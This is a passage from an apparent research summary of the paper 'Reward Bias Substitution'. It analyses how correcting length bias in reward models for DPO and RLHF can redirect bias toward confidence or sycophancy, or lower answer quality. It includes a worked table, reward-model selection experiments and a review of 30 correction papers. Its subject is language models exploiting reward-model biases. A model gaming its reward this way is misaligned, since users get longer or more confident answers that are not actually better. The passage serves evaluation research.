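Suppose the features of the starting model's answers follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, and $\rho_{LQ}$ the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. From the exact solution that DPO and RLHF share, one can work out how the correction changes the trained model's averages:

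$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, four starting models give four different results.

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Clean success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moves and quality falls |
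| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting model differs between rows. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so the scores on the test answers are too. In the last row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so removing the reward for length lowers quality.

In the published proof, $\rho_{LC}$ is positive in the two middle cases, which makes confidence fall. The paper counts a change in either direction as redirection, so the argument still holds with the sign reversed. The table uses the reversed sign because people would worry more about confidence rising.

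Fixed tests can still be informative, since the result is about what they can guarantee. In one study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked for picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning.

For DPO, the theorem applies to the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs if the correction acts directly on that reward. A length penalty inside the loss works differently, and the researchers expect the same limitation there but do not prove it.

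The theorem doesn't apply to AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena because they score answers that the trained model writes. But a single win rate doesn't show whether confidence, agreement with users or formatting changed. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, unlike the theorem's "true quality".

The researchers also found that a published correction worked less well in use than its overall results suggested. They generated 64 answers per prompt with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and used each of five reward models to select the best. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared during selection, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

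Picking the best answer to a prompt depends only on the correlation between length and reward among answers to that prompt. Across prompts, a request for an essay gets longer answers than a yes-or-no question, and a reward model may also score essays higher. Removing that cross-prompt correlation does not stop the model from scoring the longest of 64 essays highest. With the correction, one reward model's choices on GSM8K fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%, while the other four changed by less than a point.

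### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training. Five have evidence of worse results in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own tests. Twelve report better results on the trained model's answers but don't measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen, including the SimPO and SamPO papers, don't isolate the correction's effect on the trained model's quality.

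Park and colleagues' length penalty is one of the five. On TL;DR with $\beta = 0.05$, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. With 256 prompts, that drop is about 2.5 standard errors, so the newer reading seems right for that setting, although Park and colleagues called the change insignificant. Because GPT-4 was the judge, it's unclear how much of the drop came from worse summaries and how much from shorter ones.

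The review's main finding is that none of the 30 papers shows a clean success. This demanding standard requires better answers and no meaningful change in any other unwanted feature the researchers have listed. A paper can fail it by leaving out a measurement, even if its method works. The finding is therefore evidence of a gap in testing, and much weaker evidence that most corrections fail.

### Measurements on the model's own answers

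A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that researchers can tell the four results apart if they know the true quality and relevant features of the answers the model writes with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the four results. Measuring true quality is the hard part, so researchers have to use substitutes such as TriviaQA accuracy.

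They recommend using the corrected reward model in a short training run, or to select the best of several answers, and then examining the output. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest adding formatting and hedging. Tests should cover at least two starting models from different families, since the theorem's four results differ only in the starting model.

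They also want papers to report the spread of reward scores before and after a correction. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$. A model might then write shorter answers just because it stayed closer to the reference model. If a correction makes results worse, they recommend trying weaker versions of it. An improvement at half strength would suggest the full correction went too far, while no improvement at any strength would suggest it removed something useful.

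Much of this could be done for Tülu 2 without new training. Its SFT and DPO models are both public, so anyone could count how often each one hedges and test both on TriviaQA, asking for a confidence level with each answer.
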